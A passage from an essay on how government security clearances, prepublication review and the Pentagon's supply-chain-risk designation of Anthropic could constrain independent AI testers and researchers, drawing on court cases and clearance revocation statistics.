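The Washington ruling leaves companies exposed. Henderson thought the law required some deception or intent to subvert, and so did not cover a supplier that states its restrictions openly and keeps to them. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking being labeled a supply-chain risk. AI testing carries a similar risk. If Rivera's employer insisted on a contractual right to publish its disagreements with the NSA, officials could say it had refused an essential term, and under Katsas's reasoning the company would struggle to show that it had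 lost the work because of its speech. Officials would need a further argument to call the company a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. The company argued that the decision puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force for now.

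The punishment has been expensive for Anthropic but not ruinous. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet the NSA, which is part of the department that excluded Anthropic, has tested its models and consulted it about encryption. Anthropic could also afford to fight in two courts at once, and employees of OpenAI and Google and 149 former judges were among those who filed briefs on its side. A contractor with 40 staff would probably have signed rather than go to court.

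### Prepublication review

Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, his account of the fall of Saigon, in 1977. He had signed an agreement to show the agency anything he wrote about it, but he published the book without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three without hearing oral argument, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Court held that he had broken a duty of trust by not submitting the manuscript, and it awarded the government everything he had earned from the book.

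In 2019, five former officials challenged the agencies' prepublication review rules in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that the rules were vague, far too broad and set no firm deadlines. One of them, Mark Fallon, had been a naval investigator at Guantánamo Bay and had written a book against the torture of prisoners. Pentagon reviewers held the book for months and demanded more than 100 cuts. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2021, finding them reasonable under *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

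Reviewers mostly look for secrets and sometimes find them, but the process also gives officials a chance to obstruct critics. In 2020, after months of changes, a career reviewer decided that John Bolton's memoir of working for Trump no longer contained classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again. The career reviewer later said through her lawyer that appointees had interfered. Bolton published without final permission, and the government sued him. A judge refused to stop the book because copies had already reached shops, although he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement.

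An AI researcher who accepts a clearance should read the agreement closely, because obligations vary between agreements. The standard agreement for classified information forbids disclosure and requires people who are unsure whether something is classified to ask first. The agreement for compartmented intelligence also requires signers to submit drafts on related subjects for review, and agencies such as the NSA and CIA have their own rules. These obligations usually last for life.

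Suppose Cole, the university researcher without a clearance, joined a cleared panel and read the NSA's compartmented results on Tern 5. Once the company had released the model, he could still test it himself, but he would have to send his paper to the government before showing it to a journal or even a co-author. A government reviewer might cut a sentence that any other researcher could publish, because it would seem to confirm something secret if Cole wrote it. A two-month wait could be long enough for a newer model to make the paper obsolete.

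He could not easily change his mind afterwards, either, because giving up the clearance would end his access but not the duty. A year on a panel could therefore affect what he published for the rest of his career. People who already publish a lot have the most to lose, and they are also the ones whose judgment the public can to some extent assess. If the NSA's proposed clearance rule for cryptographers came with similar terms, cryptographers could not decline and carry on with the same work.

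The penalty in *Snepp* would hardly affect Cole, since academic papers earn no money. If he published without permission, he would have more reason to worry about losing his clearance, and with it his place on the panel.

### Ordinary withdrawals

Defenders of the system reply that this concerns a handful of famous people, and they are right that the number is small. In 2025 Trump's orders and an announcement by the Director of National Intelligence named roughly 100 people who were to lose their clearances, some of whom no longer had one. That is about one in 42,000 of the 4.2 million people ODNI counted as eligible in 2019. If agencies withdrew one clearance in a thousand for ordinary reasons, more than 4,000 people would lose theirs.

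Official figures on refused and revoked clearances are patchy. In ODNI's reports from the mid-2010s, some intelligence agencies refused clearances to well under 1% of the people whose cases they decided, and others refused several per cent. Agencies generally revoked existing clearances less often than they refused new ones. In the contractors' appeals that the Pentagon publishes, the most common problem is money, typically unpaid debts or taxes. A foreign spy could plausibly target someone who owes $60,000 and has hidden it from investigators, whatever that person thinks about AI.

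These figures make it very unlikely that most withdrawals are political, but they are much less useful for identifying the ones that are, because agencies record the stated ground and not the motive. Oppenheimer's case would be listed under character and associations. An agency that wanted a respectable reason to remove an AI researcher could usually find one, since most of them have foreign colleagues. The figures also omit people who gave up before a final decision. In 2014 GAO found that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security could not say how many employees had been notified that they might lose their clearance, so nobody knows how many resigned at that stage.

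Even a low rate could have a large effect. Perhaps a few dozen people outside the government would hold the clearances needed to check an AI benchmark, and they would all know one another. If one of them lost access a month after criticising the NSA, the others would notice, even if the official reason, such as a late tax return, were true.
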